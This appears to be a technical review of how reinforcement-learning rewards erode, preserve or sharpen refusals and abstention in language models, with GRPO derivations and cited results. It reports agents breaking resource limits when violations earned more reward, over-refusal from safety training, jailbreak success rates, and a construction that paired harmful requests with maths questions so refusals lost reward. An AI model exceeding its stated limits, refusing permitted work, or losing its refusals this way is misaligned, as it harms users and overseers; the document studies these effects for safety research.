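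The models were trained with GRPO on their own samples, which usually produces sparse updates, although the sparsity would have to be measured in these particular models to be sure. The training differs from a maths run in its reward. Sparsity therefore can't be what preserves refusals in general, because the same kind of update can preserve or remove them depending on the reward.

Safe behaviour can decline even when the reward doesn't favour harm. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models worked on tasks under restricted permissions. The starting model finished safely in 72.9 percent of attempts, compared with 25.0 percent for a model trained on task reward alone. These figures measure how often models kept within limits rather than how often they refused, but they are consistent with reward training eroding refusals.

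The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained with reinforcement learning complied with harmful requests when given them directly, but when asked to rate the same requests, they judged them to violate policy and to call for a refusal about as strongly as the original models did. The SFT models largely lost this judgement along with their refusals. Analysis of internal signals was consistent with these results. Reinforcement learning had mostly preserved the structure that separates harmful from harmless requests but changed what the model did with it, while SFT had caused broad drift.

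The surviving judgement of requests could still affect behaviour. An instruction to reflect on safety standards brought the reinforcement-learned models' harmfulness close to its original level, but helped the SFT models much less. The judgement may have survived because rating a request and answering it are different tasks, and training on answering did not affect rating.

Reinforcement learning also preserved other abilities better than SFT did. The Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.3 to 69.4 percent after reinforcement learning, but to 9.1 percent after SFT. The Llama model changed more, and its score on BBQ, a test of social bias, dropped from 64.1 to 49.1 percent.

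A model can keep most of its skills, and even its ability to recognise harm, while losing nearly all its refusals. A developer could miss this loss by checking only that the weights, internal signals or benchmark scores had stayed close to the original model's.

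## When refusing costs reward

An outcome reward can directly weaken refusals if the model refuses some of the training prompts. Models almost never refuse maths problems, but they sometimes refuse an exercise in breaking into a test server, a question about toxic chemicals or a request for violent fiction. When only a finished task earns a reward, a refusal scores zero, and training makes refusing less likely whenever another rollout on the same prompt succeeds. The size of this effect depends on how often the model refuses the prompt and how often its other rollouts succeed.

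### Refusals within a group of rollouts

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a security exercise. Two are refusals, two are failed attempts, and four are successes. As in the maths example with four correct answers, each success gets an advantage of +1 and every other rollout gets −1. The checker gives refusals and failed attempts the same score, so the update lowers the probability of both by the same rule.

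*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when $k$ of $N$ rollouts succeed, each failed rollout gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$.

| Refusals | Failures | Successes | Advantage of each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | −2.65 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward discourages refusing only if the same group of responses contains both a refusal and a success. If the model refuses all eight times, there is no update. The reward also doesn't discourage refusing when a problem is too hard for the model, because no response in the group scores higher than a refusal.

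Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so penalties for different refusals would mostly fall on the same tokens. Penalties for failed attempts could be more spread out, since attempts can go wrong in many ways. The original GRPO objective also divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, so each token in a 20-token refusal gets 50 times the weight of each token in a 1,000-token solution with an advantage of the same size.

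### The expected push

Let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses a prompt, and $q$ the success rate of its other responses. The expected reward is $J=(1-p)q$. To find the direction of training, treat the decision to refuse as a single choice with log-odds $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $dp/dz=p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=-p(1-p)\,q$$

In a group of $n$ rollouts, subtracting the group mean multiplies this by $(n-1)/n$, because the mean includes each rollout's own reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a more general form for any two competing responses, with the difference between the responses' expected rewards in place of $-q$.

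The push is zero if the model never refuses, always refuses or never succeeds. For a given $q$, it is strongest when the model refuses half the time. In the earlier example, the model refuses 30 percent of the time and 60 percent of the answers it attempts are correct, so the push is −0.126. If the model refuses 99.9 percent of the time and $q$ is still 0.6, the push is about −0.0006, which is 210 times weaker.

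The difference comes from how often the model samples a response other than a refusal. With groups of eight responses, about 93 percent of the groups for the borderline prompt contain both a refusal and a success. For the firmly refused prompt, only 0.8 percent of groups contain any response other than a refusal, and about 0.5 percent contain a success.

Outcome rewards should therefore erode borderline refusals first. Firm refusals should erode slowly at first, then faster, because the push against refusing grows as $p$ falls toward one half. If each prompt had its own weights and $q$ stayed fixed, lowering a refusal rate from 99.9 to 50 percent would take about 28 times as much training as lowering one from 30 to 3 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of the training in the first case would be spent getting from 99.9 to 99 percent.

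Long runs also give rare successes many chances to occur. A run the size of R1-Zero's generates about 333,000 groups of 16 rollouts. If 1 percent of those groups came from prompts with a 99.9 percent refusal rate, about 53 of them would contain at least one non-refusal, which could earn reward. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, updates on borderline prompts can also weaken firm refusals, including refusals of requests outside the training set.

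### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If $s=(1-p)q$ is the overall success rate, the push in a very large group becomes

$$-\frac{p(1-p)\,q}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}=-p\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses is among the hardest, because the model almost never earns the reward on it. The division should therefore speed up the loss of firm refusals in particular.

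Small groups limit this effect. The table gives the average push per rollout on the two prompts from the example.

| Method | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.999$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division, groups of 8 | −0.110 | −0.0005 | 210 |
| Division, groups of 8 | −0.236 | −0.0016 | 149 |
| Division, very large groups | −0.255 | −0.024 | 10 |

With groups of eight, dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation roughly doubles them on the borderline prompt and triples them on the firmly refused one, where one success in eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gives a standard deviation of 0.12 for one success in 64, which would multiply the advantages by eight. With larger groups, firm refusals should therefore erode faster relative to borderline ones.

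Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, studied the same calculation for models that choose between answering and abstaining. They found that the effect of the division changes when answers become rarer than about one per group. In their setting, discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling replacements, as *DAPO* does, speeds up the change per training step but not per rollout.

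Their analysis shows another weakness of the KL penalty. For a choice between answering and declining, the exact penalty pulls the log-odds of refusing, $z$, back toward their starting value $z_{\text{ref}}$ with a force of $\beta p(1-p)(z_{\text{ref}}-z)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. Like the reward's push, this pull contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so it fades as refusals become rare. Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO's usual code instead follows the opposite KL divergence, whose pull is $\beta(p_{\text{ref}}-p)$. That pull doesn't fade, but at $\beta=0.001$ it can't exceed 0.0003 for a prompt that the starting model refused 30 percent of the time.

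### Abstention on unanswerable maths problems

The best measurements of this pressure come from studies of abstention, because an ordinary maths reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. They added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

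They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 1,032 factual questions and 246 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini had made the competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a fact needed for the solution, and people had then checked them.

Abstention fell in every model on every set. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on the word problems fell from 30 to 8 percent, a relative drop of 73 percent, and the team reports that abstention can fall by more than 80 percent. After training, eleven of the twelve abstention rates were below 10 percent. The training problems were all meant to be answerable, so the reward could act only on abstentions from those problems, but the decline in abstention spread to unanswerable ones.

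Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which abstaining earned a reward of 1 and any answer earned 0. The table shows abstention rates after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
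| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

In the first three models, this more than undid the damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 85 percent on the word problems, compared with 30 percent originally. The small maths model hardly learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training set. This is probably because it abstained so rarely that the reward had little to reinforce, since the factor $p(1-p)$ is small for rare responses as well as nearly certain ones.

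*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) addresses the same problem in training models to give up on futile reasoning. Its starting models never gave up on their own, so there were no instances of giving up to reward. The method therefore pairs every failed attempt with an added example of giving up at the same point.

The extra abstention modestly reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90 to 85 percent on GSM8K, and the largest drop was ten points, on a set of only 40 competition problems. The tests with answerable questions covered only maths, so they cannot show whether a model that abstains on 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions has also started abstaining on factual questions it could answer.

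Other experiments also found that abstention depends on how the reward scores it. In *TruthRL* (2025), a reward that scored abstentions and wrong answers equally soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while one that scored abstentions between right and wrong answers preserved a meaningful amount. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave abstentions the same reward as correct answers. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2 percent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 percent of a set of difficult science questions. The pattern extends to search agents. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran found that Search-R1, which was never rewarded for answering "unknown", abstained on under 1 percent of unanswerable questions.

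### Why abstention is only an analogue of refusal

These experiments show that outcome rewards can nearly eliminate abstention, but they don't measure how fast refusals of harmful requests would disappear. The models Shi and colleagues studied started with average abstention rates of 20 percent or less. A safety-trained model may refuse a plainly harmful request almost every time, which makes the pressure to stop refusing much weaker. The models could also abstain on every one of thousands of training problems, whereas a typical maths or coding set contains few prompts that draw refusals.

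Abstention and refusal are also right for different reasons. A model should abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, so a developer can derive the reward for abstaining from the model's success rate. *TIAR* (2026) does this within each group of rollouts. Abstaining earns +1 if every attempt to answer fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This would not work for refusals, because a model should refuse to help build a weapon no matter how good its help would be. A reward for refusing needs separate information about which requests are harmful.

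A model can become more likely to decline for one reason and less likely to decline for another, as happened in the models that Kini and colleagues tested. A fall in abstention is therefore a reason to test a model's refusals, but it isn't enough to conclude that they have changed.

### When breaking a stated rule earns more

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* comes closer to the safety problem, because its models earned more reward by doing something their instructions prohibited. In one kind of task, an agent had to complete a set of jobs using requests to an outside service, and its instructions limited how many it could make. The agent could reach the basic goal within the limit, but extra requests let it do more work and earn a higher reward. The paper calls a violation "profitable" if it earned more than the best possible attempt that followed the rules.

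The experiments used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture of conflict tasks, where exceeding a resource limit earned reward but broke the rules, and tasks where the agent had permission to use the extra resources. At an early comparison point, a model trained with 25 percent conflict tasks committed rewarded violations in 18.8 percent of attempts on new request-limited tasks, compared with 81.3 percent for a model trained only on conflict tasks.

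Reducing the share of conflict tasks mostly delayed the violations. After 128 updates, the model trained on the 25 percent mixture committed profitable violations in 47 of 48 attempts (97.9 percent). In another kind of task, which required allocating a limited resource across several periods, the rate was 83.3 percent. The run used 256 distinct tasks with eight rollouts each, so if a quarter of them were conflict tasks, about 64 were enough to produce these rates.

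Following the rules in these tasks earned a reward, but a smaller one than breaking them. The advantage depends on how a response's reward compares with others in its group, so training can make a safe response less likely even if it scores above zero. The tasks without a conflict didn't correct this, because they allowed the agent to use the extra resources and didn't reward restraint. A set of coding prompts in which only a few draw refusals has a similar imbalance, since none of the others rewards refusing.

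The experiments don't show that refusals would disappear as quickly. The agent chose between two ways of finishing a task, not between helping and declining, and the main results come from one small model.

### A penalty large enough to change the preference

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* also tested a remedy, which subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule. Let $V_s$ be the highest reward available through a violation and $V_c$ the highest available without one. After the penalty, the best violation earns $V_s-\lambda$, so following the rules is the better choice exactly when

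$$\lambda>V_s-V_c$$

In the experiments, which used $\lambda=1$, training with the penalty from the start reduced profitable violations on request-limited tasks from 12.5 percent in the starting model to zero, while training on task reward alone raised them to 70.8 percent. The penalised model still learned to do more work when it was allowed to use extra resources. Its score for actual work rose from 0.834 to 0.965, close to the 0.999 of the model trained without a penalty. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to break the rules only partly corrected this behaviour.

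For refusals, suppose that a harmful answer earns 1 when it succeeds, but every harmful answer loses $\lambda$. The push on the log-odds of refusing becomes

$$p(1-p)(\lambda-q)$$

and favours refusing when $\lambda$ is greater than $q$. A penalty of 0.7 would be enough at a success rate of 0.6, but not after training had raised the success rate to 0.8. Any penalty above 1 would be enough at every success rate, provided that the judge detected every harmful answer. If it detected only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

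Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight rollouts refuse and score 0, while the eighth gives a successful harmful answer and scores $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. The harmful answer's advantage is +2.65 when $\lambda=0.9$ and −2.65 when $\lambda$ is either 1.1 or 10.

Che and colleagues found a similar problem with rewards that give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a mistake. With $\lambda=4.5$, a model should answer only if it has at least an 82 percent chance of being right. But when the model rarely answers, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes every penalty act like 1, so training favours answering whenever that chance is above 50 percent.

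### Paying for refusals

A developer can reward refusals instead of penalising harmful answers. If a refusal earns a reward of $c$, the push towards refusing is $p(1-p)(c-q)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing and $q$ is the average reward for attempting an answer. Refusals therefore become more common when $c$ is greater than $q$.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of comparison in seven settings, most of them logic or coding tasks. One response earned a fixed reward without a check, while the other earned a reward only if a checker accepted it. In one setting, a model solved about 70 percent of the grade-school maths problems it attempted, and it could earn a fixed reward by replying "I don't know" instead. No run in any setting collapsed into the fixed-reward response if attempts earned more on average at the start.

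When attempts initially earned less reward than refusals, some runs still avoided collapse because the model's success rate rose during training. In control runs, attempts were rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate, so improvement didn't increase the reward. Every control run collapsed if attempts initially earned less than refusals. These experiments didn't divide by the standard deviation; according to the paper, doing so would shift the break-even point.

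In those tasks, attempting was the honest response, so improvement helped. If a successful answer to a harmful request still earned reward, improvement would make the model less safe. A fixed reward for refusing could be enough at first but too small once the model got better at the task. Giving no reward for harmful answers would avoid this.

Rewarding any response that declines can also make a model decline far too often. *KARL* (2026) explains that when no rollout answers a question correctly, abstaining gets a positive advantage if its reward is higher than the reward for a wrong answer, so hard questions keep pushing the model to abstain. Within ten training steps, models in the experiments by Che and colleagues stopped answering questions they could demonstrably still solve. The average reward rose from below zero toward zero as this happened, so the training curve appeared to show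 improvement.

### Beam and the cost in over-refusal

Safety training can avoid rewarding every refusal by using different criteria for harmful and harmless requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for Beam, an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, a judge model passed responses to harmful requests if they refused or steered the conversation elsewhere, and passed responses to harmless requests if they answered. The training data had five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

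These tasks made up 5 percent of the training mixture for a version of the model devoted to safety and alignment. Reflection left out tasks that this version already handled reliably after SFT. Given the $p(1-p)$ factor, such tasks would probably have produced few updates anyway. Reflection then distilled this version and another, trained mainly on coding and other agent tasks, into the final model.

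| Stage | Relative change in refusing harmful requests | Relative change in answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation | −4.4% | +9.9% |

Reflection saw the same pattern throughout its training iterations. Reinforcement learning made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and distillation partly reversed this. If the percentage changes compound, the final model refused about 3.5 percent more harmful requests than it had after SFT and answered about 1.6 percent fewer harmless ones. In Reflection's own test, it refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones. The reversal may have come from the other model in the merger, the distillation method or both.

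Training on five harmful tasks for every harmless one may have contributed to the over-refusal. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones, and each update changes the log-odds of refusing by the same amount for both. Each harmful request then pushes the model toward refusing with a strength of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and each harmless one pushes it toward answering with a strength of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. With equal numbers of each, the model would move toward answering. At five to one, the total is 0.45 toward refusing and 0.16 toward answering, so the model would refuse more requests of both kinds.

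This conflict should be smaller for a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well, and larger models seem to do better. In Reflection's early tests, increasing the safety model from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, nearly halved over-refusal and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1 percent.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar spillover when they rewarded two coding models for identifying buggy programs. They also gave a smaller reward, without checking the verdict, when a model called a program correct. When the average reward for a bug report was about twice the reward for the unchecked verdict, the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times as large, the two models recognised only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs.

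Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, included harmless prompts to prevent a collapse into blanket refusal, but argue that a single score for the whole response is still too crude. It can give the same reward to a refusal based on careful reasoning and to one the model would have given anyway. They therefore scored the reasoning and the final answer separately on harmful prompts. They rewarded the reasoning for exploring a harmful interpretation of the request, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe.

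When the whole response received the sum of both rewards, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response made training stable. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the tested open models of its class.

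## How sharpening settles borderline refusals

Training can make a model more consistent in how it responds to a prompt, even if the training favours neither refusing nor answering. Sharpening moves probability toward the responses the model already favoured. If it affects refusals, a model that refuses a borderline prompt in most samples will come to refuse it almost every time, and a model that usually answers the prompt will come to answer it almost every time.

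Researchers usually track sharpening through entropy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) computes it at each token as

$$-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and then averages over tokens and prompts. Entropy is zero when the model always picks the same token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Entropy collapse is a steep fall to a very low level during training.

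### Two prompts with an unchanged average

To imitate sharpening, raise each probability to the fourth power and divide by the total so that they sum to 1 again. If the model refuses a prompt 60 percent of the time, the new refusal rate is

$$\frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4+0.4^4}\approx 0.84$$

By the same calculation, a refusal rate of 40 percent drops to about 16 percent. The average over the two prompts stays at 50 percent, so a paper that reported only the average would show no change, even though the model now refuses one prompt far more often than the other.

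Sharpening would show up in the chance that exactly one of two samples for the same prompt is a refusal. For a refusal probability $p$, this chance is $2p(1-p)$, which falls from 48 to 28 percent on both prompts.

The average refusal rate does change if the prompts lean toward refusal or toward compliance. Adding a third prompt with a refusal rate of 90 percent, which sharpening raises to nearly 100, makes the average go from 63 to 67 percent. Sharpening can therefore make a fairly safe model look a little safer without any reward for refusing. Sharpening also matters when users try the same prompt repeatedly. If the model refuses 99 percent of the time, 256 attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one answer. After the same sharpening, the chance is about three in a million.

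Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect without any training. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. If the choice between refusing and answering depends on one token, sampling at 0.25 instead of 1 raises a 60 percent refusal rate to 84 percent. At 0.6, the temperature Cho and colleagues used, the two prompts would show refusal rates of 66 and 34 percent. Greedy decoding would give 100 and 0 percent before and after sharpening, so the change wouldn't show up. If a training run only sharpened the model's probabilities, testing the trained model at a higher temperature would restore the original rates.

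### How reward lowers entropy

Suppose each possible response $y$ to a prompt has its own score, or logit, $z(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{z(y)}$. A small change $\Delta z$ in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(y),\,\Delta z(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when training mostly raises the logits of responses that were already likely. *LightReasoner* (2025) notes that entropy can rise when the advantage goes mainly to unlikely responses.

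In practice, entropy usually falls quickly. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) applied three algorithms without a KL penalty to eleven open models. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance. The paper also found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

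Part of the reason is that correct answers the model already favours gain more than correct answers it rarely gives. Take the earlier maths problem, which the model solves by method A in 20 percent of samples and by method B in 1 percent. The nearest policy that always succeeds would keep that 20-to-1 ratio. A plain policy-gradient step changes it, because the expected push on each logit is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-J)$, where $J$ is the success rate of 0.21. The push is 0.158 for A and 0.0079 for B, so A's logit rises 20 times as fast and B becomes less likely relative to A, even though both are correct.

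Direct reward pressure against refusing differs from sharpening. If a model refuses a training prompt in 90 percent of samples and only answers earn reward, the refusal rate falls, and entropy rises until that rate reaches 50 percent, then falls. Sharpening would raise the refusal rate above 90 percent. An ordinary correctness reward therefore doesn't strengthen whichever response is more common. Sharpening can settle a refusal only if the reward favors the more common response or the loss of entropy spreads from the training prompts to other prompts.

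Training can avoid entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra term that held entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on competition problems still rose, and ended higher than without the term. Raising GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 also prevented the collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Different clipping settings can therefore lead two studies with the same reward to sharpen their models by quite different amounts.

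Average entropy is a poor predictor of what a model will do. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71 percent of MATH500. The average is probably even less informative about refusals, because it covers thousands of tokens of mathematics, while a refusal may depend on the first few tokens of a reply to a different kind of prompt.

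### What happens to borderline maths problems

The best evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model answer more consistently comes from maths, where researchers often sample many answers to each problem. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 declined. Across the benchmarks, trained models did better than the starting models at small $k$ but worse at large $k$. On the Minerva problem set, training Qwen2.5-7B increased the number of problems it solved nearly 100 percent of the time and the number it never solved, while fewer problems had success rates of 10 or 20 percent. If borderline refusals became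 polarised in a similar way, a model would refuse more of those prompts almost always or never, and fewer only some of the time.

Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explained the narrowing by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This recovered only a little of the lost coverage, so training had done more than lower the effective temperature. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ kept pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower.

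The team concluded that current RLVR doesn't give models new reasoning abilities, a conclusion others dispute. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that pass@256 has almost no room to improve on most training problems. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so further training can make it more reliable but can't raise its pass@256. Between epochs 5 and 20 of their run, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

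They then followed individual problems and found that some the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. The overall decline hid the gains, much as an average refusal rate can hide changes in both directions. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite other work that found new solutions after reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities when SFT has already taught it the basic skills.

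This dispute matters less for refusals. On a borderline prompt, the starting model already refuses sometimes and answers other times, so sharpening can make it do one or the other consistently without teaching it anything new.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Some training methods have no answer key, so they sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct and reward the responses that agree with it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such a reward strengthens the model's initial preference. With a KL penalty, the optimum of each round is again an exponential tilt, this time of the current model toward the majority answer. If refusals count as a single answer and start at 60 percent, at $\beta=1$ they reach 80 percent after one round, 92 after two and 97 after three. Real training moves only part of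 the way to the optimum in each round. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step increases its probability. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar result for the single most likely output, in an analysis that ignores the randomness of sampling.

That randomness matters most on borderline prompts. Suppose the model refuses 60 percent of the time and all its other responses count as the same answer. In a vote among 64 samples, refusals win about 93 percent of the time. With eight samples, they win 59 percent of the time, tie 23 percent and lose 17 percent. A small vote can therefore push the model toward the response it gives less often.

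The closest experimental test by He and colleagues used a related reward, based on the model's confidence rather than agreement. They trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 maths problems and checked its greedy answer. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the initial preference, right or wrong. It changed the greedy answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

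In a larger run with majority voting, entropy fell faster than with an answer key. Accuracy at first matched or beat that of ordinary training but later declined, even as the majority-vote reward kept rising.

### Majority voting with harmful prompts in the mix

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test questions themselves, with a majority vote in place of the answer key. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested how it affects safety in five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the majority answer from 64 samples, and GRPO without a KL penalty rewarded the responses that matched that answer.

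The maths problems came from the AMC competitions. In some runs, the team added 60 harmful prompts for every 100 maths problems. In others, it added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. It tested the models on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past refusals, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakV-28k before and after each kind of training.

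| Model | Maths only | Maths and JailbreakV-28k prompts | Maths and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 24% | 27% → 5% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 21% | 22% → 10% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 7% | 9% → 2% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 4% | 5% → 1% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 3% |

Training on maths alone hardly changed attack success. Across three jailbreak sets and five models, 14 of the 15 changes were between −6 and +2 percentage points. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate fell from 35 to 5 percent. This fall was larger than the one after training on WildJailbreak prompts, and the paper doesn't explain it.

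Attack success rose in all five models when harmless prompts were added. According to the team, this happened because rewarding the models for following instructions made them more likely to comply with any request, including harmful ones.

The effect of adding harmful prompts is clearer when the other two jailbreak sets are included. For each column below, the team trained the model on a mixture containing prompts from the named set, then tested it on held-out prompts from the same set. Llama Artifacts is a set of attacks tuned against Llama 8B.

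| Model | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour is dominant on the added prompts. The figures support this better for safe behaviour than for harmful compliance. Attack success started below 50 percent in 12 of the 15 cases with harmful prompts, then fell in 11 and stayed at 1 percent in the other. Harmful compliance was the majority behaviour at first in the remaining three cases, all on Llama Artifacts. It increased in Qwen 1.5B, barely changed in Llama 8B and disappeared in Qwen 0.5B. The rule that the majority behaviour grows stronger therefore fits 12 of the 15 cases, one fewer than the rule that harmful compliance always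 falls.

The one increase, from 82 to 94 percent, may also be partly noise. The paper gives Qwen 1.5B's starting rate on Llama Artifacts as 76 percent in one table and 82 in another, and Llama 1B's as 0 and 18 percent. The two tables may have used different held-out prompts.

Sharpening each prompt separately does not easily explain some of the large falls in compliance. Qwen 1.5B complied with 36 percent of WildJailbreak attacks before training and only 2 percent afterwards. If it had reliably complied with about a third of the prompts and refused the others, sharpening would have left both groups unchanged. The model had probably become more inclined to refuse such prompts in general.

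Some of the apparent safety may come from worse output. Every model's accuracy on the maths problems was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on maths alone. With WildJailbreak prompts in the mixture, Llama 1B solved 1.2 percent of the problems, down from 6.2 percent before any training, and often gave a stock reply that the answer was 0. A model this degraded might also fail to give useful answers to harmful requests.

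A control run shows that the reward on harmful prompts mattered. The team withheld all reward when the winning label wasn't a number, so most harmful prompts earned none. When Qwen 0.5B trained on the mixture with JailbreakV-28k under this rule, attack success didn't fall and maths accuracy didn't drop.

The team got around the rule by combining a harmful request and a maths question in one prompt and telling the model to answer both. Each response could then end in a number, and the model lost reward when it refused. With prompts built from Llama Artifacts, the attack success rate against Llama 8B on JailbreakV-28k rose to 45 percent. With prompts built from JailbreakV-28k, the rate rose until step 100 and then returned to its usual level.

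### Why the vote favours refusals

The training software counted the final token of each response as that response's vote. Khattar and colleagues argue that this made refusals easier to amplify, because refusals tend to end in the same few ways while the endings of harmful answers vary more.

Suppose three of eight rollouts refuse and end in the same word, while the other five give harmful answers that each end in a different word. The refusals win the vote because their word gets three votes and every other word gets one. Each refusal then gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each harmful answer gets about −0.77, even though most responses complied. This could explain how Qwen 0.5B's attack success rate fell from 74 percent to zero, but the team doesn't report the votes for that case.

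The result therefore depends on how the software extracts an answer from each response. In another version, every response without a number received the same empty label, so a refusal and a harmful answer written entirely in words would count as agreeing and receive the same reward. Preliminary runs with this version sometimes gave a stronger shift toward safety, but not consistently across models and attacks. The stronger shift may occur because harmful answers contain numbers more often, for example in numbered steps, and so lose the vote.

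Stereotyped wording could favour refusals even without a vote. Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of ten answers, each with a probability of 6 percent. Raising the probability of every complete response to the fourth power and renormalising gives a refusal rate of 99.5 percent, although the model originally answered more often than it refused. In the earlier example with two prompts, the 40 percent refusal rate fell because all answers counted as one response. Real training is closer to the new calculation if it sharpens the choice of exact wording, and closer to the earlier one if it sharpens the choice between refusing and answering. The difference could be large, since refusals tend to open with the same few words.

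### Whether the loss of entropy spreads

These experiments show that a majority-vote reward can change refusals when the training data includes harmful prompts. It is less certain that ordinary training on maths also settles borderline refusals, because the loss of entropy would have to spread to prompts outside the training data.

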